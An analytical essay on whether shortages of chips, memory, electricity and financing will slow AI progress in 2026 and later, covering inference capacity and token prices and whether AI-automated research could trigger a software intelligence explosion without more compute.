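An AI chip has three main components. Logic circuits do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and feeds it to the logic circuits quickly, and advanced packaging joins the two with dense wiring. A shortage of any one of them limits the number of finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of the main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the supply of the most advanced logic.

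A company that needs more logic chips for AI can outbid phone and laptop makers for space in existing factories. But when AI already uses nearly all the memory and packaging capacity, somebody has to build more.

Packaging was the scarcest of the three in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The shortage then eased because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was expanding its packaging capacity, from 13,000–16,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. A bottleneck in one component can therefore clear fairly quickly, but another component then limits production.

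The next bottleneck was memory. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as its earlier H200, and by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. SK hynix, a leading producer, said in October 2026 that its output of HBM and ordinary working memory was effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). SK hynix (2026) expects the shortage to last through 2030, because the most advanced manufacturing processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build.

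SK hynix has a reason to predict strong demand when it speaks to shareholders, but its contracts and profits also suggest that demand is strong. It had long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, and it kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit, which is hard to do unless customers have few alternatives. A sold-out supplier can still add capacity. SK hynix plans to expand faster in 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines.

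Logic chips could become the next constraint. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year and total production stayed flat, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. Production will grow, but a new factory takes two to three years. TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and another in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a summary of the company's October investor call.

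Chipmakers have been reluctant to expand because they fear being left with idle factories. Hindustan Times reports that five big cloud companies had tripled their yearly investment since 2024, to more than $750 billion, while about 50 of the largest hardware suppliers had raised theirs by only half. TSMC has since become more willing to invest. *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in July the company raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion, from no more than $56 billion, and added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona. Most of that money will not produce chips until towards the end of the decade.

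TSMC's growth gives a rough idea of how fast AI computing power could grow once AI companies can no longer take chips from other customers. The company expects its sales to rise 44% in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power AI chips provide per dollar has historically grown about 30% a year. If spending on AI chips also grew 44% a year, the computing power added each year would be about 1.9 times the previous year's. That is still very fast, but less than half the fourfold annual growth that the leading laboratories are used to.

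### Electricity and local opposition

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double today's figure. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. The IEA also tracked 93 large sites built for AI, whose capacity had grown tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are finished.

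The world's data centres have about 120 GW of capacity, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). That is not nearly enough for the laboratories to keep growing as fast as they have. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW kept tripling every year, it would reach 51 GW at the end of 2028 and 154 GW a year later, which is more than the IEA expects the whole world to add. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 is somewhere above 10 GW, already below the 17 GW that tripling would give by the end of that year.

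Getting power to a site takes longer than generating it. A data centre takes two or three years to build and a high-voltage line or substation about twice as long, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*. Delivery of power transformers used to take 6 to 12 months and now takes 24 to 48. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more electricity than the grid can supply even at its peak, and the IEA says not all will be built.

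Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but turbines are scarce too. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the agency's report, puts the on-site capacity proposed for data centres at 70 GW, of which only 5.6 GW is under construction.

These delays already affect the IEA's forecasts. Investment boomed in the year after its 2025 report, but *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) left the main projection for 2030 almost unchanged because of equipment shortages. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also from the IEA, says electricity use could grow faster than expected after 2030, as today's investment in factories and power equipment starts to increase supply. Electricity is therefore more likely to slow the growth of computing power in the late 2020s than to limit it permanently.

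Local opposition causes further delays. Protests and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data-centre projects in 2025, according to one count cited by Hindustan Times. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but more than ten other states were considering similar ones.

Comparing the $156 billion with the $565 billion that the world invested in data centres in 2025 exaggerates the effect of opposition, because the $156 billion includes delayed projects as well as abandoned ones. A developer turned away by one county can also try another, and many planned projects would never have been built anyway. Opposition has so far affected where companies build more than how much they build. State-wide bans would be harder to avoid. Many opponents blame data centres for higher electricity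 bills, although the IEA has not yet found a clear relationship between the two.

### Money

Laboratories order far more compute than they can pay for from profits. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies had raised for it, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

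Most of the debt pays for chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up for this deal. The company buys systems based on Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Similar financing provided another $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

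Lenders accept lower interest rates when they have such support. Broadcom backs the largest part of the debt, $24 billion, which pays 5.75%. Another $4.5 billion has no backing and pays 8.5%. Broadcom's backing explains only part of this gap of 2.75 percentage points, because the backed lenders are also repaid first. Without either protection, interest on the $24 billion might cost about $660 million more a year. That is expensive but affordable for a company whose annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute.

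The conclusion is convincing for 2026 and 2027 but less so for later years, because the next deals are much larger. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. At the top of that estimate, the plan would cost about $1 trillion, or 20 times the debt raised for Anthropic's programme. The guarantees would also be weakest when lenders needed them most, because a fall in demand for AI could cause Anthropic to miss its payments while also reducing the resale value of its chips and the profits of its suppliers.

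The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck, drawing on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and have much less money of their own than Google or Microsoft, so they may run short of capital sooner. Some larger companies are also under strain. The ratings firm Moody's warned in July 2026 that investment plans could damage the credit of six big data-centre builders, which together had about $460 billion of direct debt, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Another agency had just downgraded one of them, Oracle, to one notch above junk. Alphabet, Google's parent, announced a record profit and higher spending plans that month, and its shares fell more than 7%.

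Investors could stop the growth of compute much sooner than a shortage of chips or electricity would, because they can lose confidence within weeks. The physical limits are fairly predictable, since factories and power lines take years to build and their owners announce them in advance.

### How much a slowdown would delay AI

If funding holds up, the limits on chips and power point to slower growth in computing power from about 2028 or 2029. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

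In their model, slower growth in compute reduces progress twice, directly through smaller training runs and indirectly through fewer experiments, which they treat as the only source of better algorithms. In symbols:

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_C

Here g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon and g_C is the growth rate of all compute used for research and training, both on a logarithmic scale. γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and λ/β measures how strongly algorithms respond to experimental compute. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Suppose compute quadruples every year and the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute then only doubles every year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles every 14 months.

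The forecast does not require separate values for γ and λ/β. Whitfill and colleagues calculated the ratio of past growth in OpenAI's time horizons to past growth in its compute, then applied it to the company's own spending projections up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
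|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay, since a model can succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time well before it can succeed at them 80% of the time.

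The delays could be longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. In the two model families the researchers tested, the gains from extra compute levelled off slightly among the largest models. This was partly because Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, but some levelling off remained after correcting for this. When the researchers allowed for such diminishing returns, the one-week milestone was delayed by seven years instead of two. They treated this as weak evidence because they had tested only two families.

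They could also be much shorter, because the model leaves out research done by AI systems. A laboratory could run more of these systems without hiring anyone, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until AI labour starts to drive progress by itself. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend only somewhat, because more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. They also thought AI would automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

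METR attributed the speed-up at Anthropic mostly to AI assistants. This is an early sign that strict proportionality may be failing, although the speed-up could still fit the model if Anthropic's experimental compute had grown much faster than before.

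## Is there enough computing power to run AI for everyone who wants it?

A laboratory trains a model once, but chips must do new work every time someone uses it. However capable a model is, the amount of work it does for society depends on how many chips are running it. If ten times as many people use AI and each uses it ten times as heavily, companies need close to 100 times as much compute, as Heim explains in Scientific American. In contrast, heavy users of most older internet services, such as Google's office software, cost the provider little more than light users, so a flat monthly fee works and the provider can add customers quickly. A shortage of compute for running models could delay AI's effect on society even if training were going well.

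### The shortage of spring 2026

Demand rose sharply in early 2026 because of agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and use far more tokens than a chat. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Anthropic began limiting its subscribers' use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific Time on weekdays. Its API was down for almost 23 hours in the 90 days to April 8, an uptime of 98.95%. At the 99.99% that software companies typically promise, it would have been down for 13 minutes. The head of Retool, a software company, preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI's because of the outages.

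OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free chips for coding and business products. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* lists other restrictions from the same weeks. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant, Copilot, and the coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas. OpenAI started charging business users of Codex by the token instead of by the message.

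The price of renting chips rose too. An hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced generation at the time, went from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to an index from the data company Ornn. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported that the index reached $4.95 later in April, up from $2.31 in early March. Part of this was a recovery, since rents for most Nvidia chips had fallen earlier in the year. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts the low point for one Blackwell chip, the B200, at about 23% below its January level. But new customers did have trouble finding chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

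AI companies mostly responded by limiting use instead of raising prices. Heim says they preferred to let everyone have some access, and they were also competing fiercely for users.

### Prices and limits at the end of the year

Rents kept rising into October, when a B200 cost 120% more to rent than in January and the older H200 cost 160% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reported that Baseten, a company that runs AI models for others, learned in June that renewing its B200 leases in October would cost about 94% more.

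In November, SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two of the newest Blackwell systems had fallen 10% in a month, the first monthly fall for many contracts. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and for uses where network speed matters little, while large, well-connected blocks were getting more expensive (IBTimes UK, *'Actually Online Right Now'*). Musk's company SpaceX rents out chips, so it gains from high prices, but he was also trying to rent chips from others to run its own model, Grok.

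Some companies had rented more computing power than they needed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and brokers said that some AI startups were quietly renting out spare servers. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rates for smaller customers from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to others at around $5 an hour, compared with $6.53 on Ornn's index. Chips had become easier to find, but $5 was still well above the roughly $3.15 an hour that an H200 cost in late April, during the spring shortage, by Tunguz's figures.

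World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, suggests that the chips may simply have been poorly distributed, with some companies holding too many and others too few. It also warns that rental indexes mostly cover smaller cloud companies, while the largest companies account for most of the demand.

Limits on users had loosened but not disappeared. In May, Anthropic temporarily raised the weekly limits for Claude Code, its coding tool, by 50%. In September it replaced this with a permanent increase of 25% over the old level. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) points out that this was 17% less than users had been getting all summer. A promotion that lasted until November 17 let subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan use Anthropic's Fable models for up to half of their weekly limit, according to Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026). The share of software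 companies charging by use also rose, from 35% to 42% in the second quarter, according to a study cited in IT Brew's *In 2026, IT pros managed a blur of AI pricing*.

### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens per second the chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6, then the most capable model that anyone could download. Kimi has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The chips sit in racks of 72. A GB200 rack can do 720 quadrillion low-precision operations per second and read 576 terabytes per second from its memory.

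The chips first process all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, including any documents or code. At two FLOP per parameter per token, an 8,000-token prompt takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 0.7 milliseconds on one rack. Relating the tokens to one another brings this to about one millisecond. The rack also has to load the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. This takes 0.9 milliseconds, but one load serves every prompt the rack is processing at the time, so with many prompts, arithmetic limits the speed.

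Writing the answer is different because each token depends on the one before. The rack has to load the parameters again for every new token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 870 milliseconds of loading but only half a millisecond of arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read from memory, therefore limits how fast the rack can write an answer.

Companies share this cost by batching, which means loading the parameters once and using them to produce the next token for many users. Each extra user adds only about half a millisecond of loading over the whole answer, for the stored results of their own conversation. The rack can also do the arithmetic for new prompts while it waits for memory. With B users, the time to read all the prompts and write all the answers is then roughly

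T = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for loading. With 100 users, T is 919 milliseconds, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 users, T is about 1,300 milliseconds, and output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits output, so extra users slow everyone's answers without raising total output.

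Real racks do worse than this. Epoch AI compared a fuller version of the model with 111 tests of a nearly identical Kimi model, and the best fit had chips reaching 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth. That lowered the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. The world total depends heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Prompt length | Typical use | Answer tokens per second, worldwide |
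|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | An average request from a coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | A long coding session | 500 million |

Long prompts cost more to serve because they need more arithmetic and each user's stored conversation takes longer to load. At $4.08 per chip-hour, a rack costs about $294 an hour and can write 1.44 billion tokens in that time, which works out to about 20 cents per million. If output falls 40-fold with the longest prompts, as it does in the table, a million tokens cost about $8. As one would expect from this difference, the limits introduced in spring 2026 fell most heavily on agents.

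### Supply against demand

Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing much faster. The number of tokens Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year, and so has one estimate of the total for all providers.

Supply started well ahead of demand, though. Use across all providers is estimated at about 5 billion tokens a second, including prompts. Epoch AI's figures, with prompts also counted, put supply at 65 to 180 billion, or 13 to 35 times as much. One reason for a shortage despite this margin is that the leading models are probably larger than Kimi. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token. If half of that price was profit and Kimi was sold at cost, as Epoch AI guesses, GPT-5.5 took nearly four times as much computing power per token. Chips also can't be moved quickly to the company that needs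 them, and demand peaks during working hours. Laboratories use many chips for research too, but the supply estimate leaves out 60% of the world's computing power, and the two roughly offset each other.

If use grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the margin shrinks by a factor of 2.9 every year. A margin of 13 to 35 would last between 2 and 3.5 years. If the typical token took as much computing power to produce as one from GPT-5.5, the margin would last between one and two years.

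Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens programmers might use. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million answer tokens from Kimi. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million a day. If all the programmers who use AI every day, perhaps 14 million people, used it at rates between these two, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion answer tokens a second. The world's Blackwell chips could supply that with 25,000-token prompts but could fall far short with 128,000-token prompts.

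These measures of demand are weak. A token from a small model that summarises search results uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a token from a leading model, yet each counts as one token. whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible* reports that even the 90th-percentile token on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, came from a model well below the best available. Apple's $300 was a limit, and engineers may have spent much less.

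Token counts also depend on price. When OpenAI discounted its small Luna model in summer 2026, Luna's daily use on OpenRouter rose 13.8-fold, while use of the full-price Sol model rose 1.1-fold. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other companies, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Falling prices may therefore explain part of the tenfold growth, and that part would slow if prices stopped falling.

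If demand at a fixed price did grow tenfold a year, prices would have to rise until enough users gave up or switched to something cheaper. The size of the rise would depend on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, closing a 2.9-fold gap takes a 2.9-fold price rise every year. Lisk's (2026) New York University thesis estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 for individual products on OpenRouter, which would mean a fourfold rise. If the whole market became more expensive at once, users would have fewer alternatives, so the rise could be larger.

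### Cheaper models as a way out

The average price that businesses paid for tokens, by contrast, fell 41% between March and September 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026) attributes the falling prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

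The average price can fall while the best models get more expensive. In July, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million answer tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5, and a few days later OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, according to Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*. Epoch AI had expected a similar pattern in May, with high prices for the largest models and ordinary users moving to smaller ones.

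The move to smaller models is the best argument that a shortage would do little harm. Better methods let a small model match a large one from the year before, so the same chips can serve many more people at a given level of ability. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as GPT-5 the previous August, and cost far less than GPT-5.5. The economist Demirer found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen about 1,000-fold. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that the cheapest open model of comparable ability completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed one.

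Businesses seem to be taking advantage of this. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, says the companies that use AI most are also slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of their work. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token use in Ramp's data grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold. The lower spending per token is bad news for investors in data centres, but it means each dollar buys more AI.

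However, cheaper models don't remove the demand for expensive ones. Demirer also found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant up to late 2025, which suggests that as old abilities became cheap, many users moved on to better models. Users may also be slow to switch. Lisk's estimates imply that when one product's price rises by 10%, use of a typical rival rises by about 1.3% if both are open or both are proprietary, but by less than 0.1% if one is open and the other is proprietary. The 2026 price cuts suggest that businesses are more willing to switch than these estimates imply, at least when the savings are large.

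In the meantime, the people most likely to miss out on the best models are subscribers on cheap plans and anyone whose work needs long prompts but earns little money. A software company can pay for an agent that reads a whole codebase because programmers' time is expensive, but a legal charity with equally long case files may not be able to afford one. Small cloud companies and startups also have less bargaining power. In late 2025 CoreWeave began asking its smaller customers for three-year contracts instead of one-year ones. In August 2026 an Indian provider expected cloud prices in India to rise 15–20% over the next 12 to 18 months, according to The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. November's price cuts gave small customers some relief.

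Judging by the gap between Kimi and GPT-5, these users would wait about nine months for an ability to become cheap. For most office work, that delay is short compared with the time a firm needs to reorganise around a new tool. It matters more where people compete directly, as in software security, because an attacker with the newest model may face a defender who can only afford last year's.

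## Could AI systems speed up AI research without more computing power?

Once an AI system can do an AI researcher's job, a laboratory can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. If those copies find better algorithms, the same chips can run more copies or better ones, and these can find further improvements. If this loop made AI progress faster and faster without any more chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the loop could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

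The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would soon have far more ideas than they could test. They could waste less compute than human researchers do, but once they had eliminated the waste, progress would slow, because each new improvement takes more experiments to find than the last.

### How much compute goes into experiments

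Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. According to press reports, OpenAI's spending that year included $3 billion on compute for training and $1 billion on compute for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. The largest final run, for GPT-4.5, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three to five and a half months. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and a price of $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $350 million. Epoch AI estimated that all the final runs together cost about $500 million.

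Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

Some of the rest paid for generating synthetic text and training models that the companies never released, rather than for experiments. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending. Even so, the companies would hardly spend this much on experiments if their researchers could get the same results by thinking harder. But they made these choices when skilled researchers were scarce and expensive, and they might choose differently if research labour were almost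 free.

### How far extra researchers could get with the same chips

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is research effort, E is experimental compute and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

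Suppose that E and L have equal weight and both equal 1 today, so R is also 1. If compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit, and ρ is negative, then L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the limit is (1/2)^(−1), or 2, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the research effort. With ρ = −0.2, the elasticity is 0.83 and the limit is (1/2)^(−5), or 32.

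| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

The elasticity makes only a modest difference with ten times the labour, but with a million times the labour it determines whether research speeds up twofold or a thousandfold. These speed-ups apply to research at its present difficulty, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

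Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used this reasoning to argue that an explosion driven by software alone was unlikely. It borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to between five- and sixfold. It also noted that experimental compute and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in other software fields, which suggests that one depends on the other.

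Its last piece of evidence, from 2025, was that programming libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding up the research. That evidence is weaker now, because METR has since attributed most of a large speed-up at Anthropic to AI assistants.

### Evidence from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

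They looked at how the laboratories responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. A laboratory should buy much more compute per employee if compute can easily replace researchers' work, and keep the same mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

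The data involved a lot of guesswork. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each laboratory was probably using. They took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates for published models. Nobody had a record of research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, a ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

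They then estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. With research compute and labour as the inputs, it was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so the two would replace each other easily and there would be no limit on the speed-up. With labour and near-frontier experiments as the inputs, it was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

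The near-frontier version assumes that an experiment is useful only if it is a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, such as 1%. If the price of compute halves while the largest run becomes ten times as big, an experiment at 1% of that size needs ten times as much compute and costs five times as much. In the first version, a laboratory that buys more compute in these conditions is taking advantage of a lower price, whereas in the near-frontier version it is paying a higher price for experiments that researchers' work can't replace. Better algorithms don't help in the near-frontier version, because the laboratory also uses them in its largest run and experiments still have to be the same fraction of its size.

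The near-frontier result is especially fragile. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can run never changes, so the data can't show the effect of changing it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated "training" from "research" in its accounts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either elasticity, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could distort both.

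The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just below 1. But with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 caps the speed-up at roughly 300-fold, which is too high to matter much in practice.

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when an explosion could happen if AI fully replaced human researchers. Their answer depends on the returns to research, which are roughly the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles (λ/β in the standard model of innovation). If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires returns above 1. If it is exactly 1, the fixed supply of compute weakens the feedback loop, so the returns multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. With returns of 1.5 and equal weights, for example, the product is 0.75, so progress slows down.

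If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. However, they don't account for the possibility that experiments may also need less computing power as algorithms improve.

### Could researchers need fewer chips?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

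Davidson doubts the objection that experiments on older models teach researchers little about future ones, because researchers may be able to predict the results of large training runs from smaller and smaller ones. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs had also grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it had not.

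This argument is weaker than it seems. The leading laboratories were taking a growing share of the world's compute, so their own supply grew almost as fast as their training runs. Each may therefore have been able to run about as many near-frontier experiments as before. Researchers can also miss important ideas if they run only small experiments. The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so a test on very small models would have understated it.

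Davidson also expects AI systems that do research to choose their experiments better. They could think more carefully before using any chips, make fewer mistakes and stop unpromising runs early. Studies of manufacturing measure what happens when a factory gets more workers, but an intelligence explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster. In one survey, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee, and the median estimate was six times.

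That is a large gain, but it is a guess, and better choices can't make every experiment succeed. Cunningham and colleagues describe two reasons why such gains might run out. First, some improvements have a low limit. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. Second, some improvements affect only part of the process. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, reducing one step's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress depends on the other step. AI research might then speed up for a while and slow down again.

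Davidson has good reasons to distrust elasticities from other industries. The published estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up somewhere between twofold and a hundredfold. Most come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. AI researchers can also test an idea on a model a thousand times smaller, which has no equivalent in, for example, a washing-machine factory.

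Elasticity estimates that cover longer periods tend to be higher, close to 1. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Human firms take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. That may be too optimistic, because a laboratory would have to test new ways of doing research, and some tests would need chips. Doubts about the manufacturing figures don't show that the true elasticity for AI is higher. Epoch AI conceded that its evidence was poor but still considered other industries a better guide than assuming that AI research is unusual.

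Davidson bases his own estimate mainly on which speed limits he finds believable. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by less than a factor of ten, and even a limit of 30 seems rather low to him. He therefore puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This is the weakest part of the argument because it relies on intuition about the question in dispute, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower limit.

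He concludes that compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He defines an explosion as effective compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10–40%. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so an explosion would have to fit five years of progress into one. Someone who thinks this very unlikely could still expect AI to double or triple the pace of research.

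### How fast and how large an explosion could be

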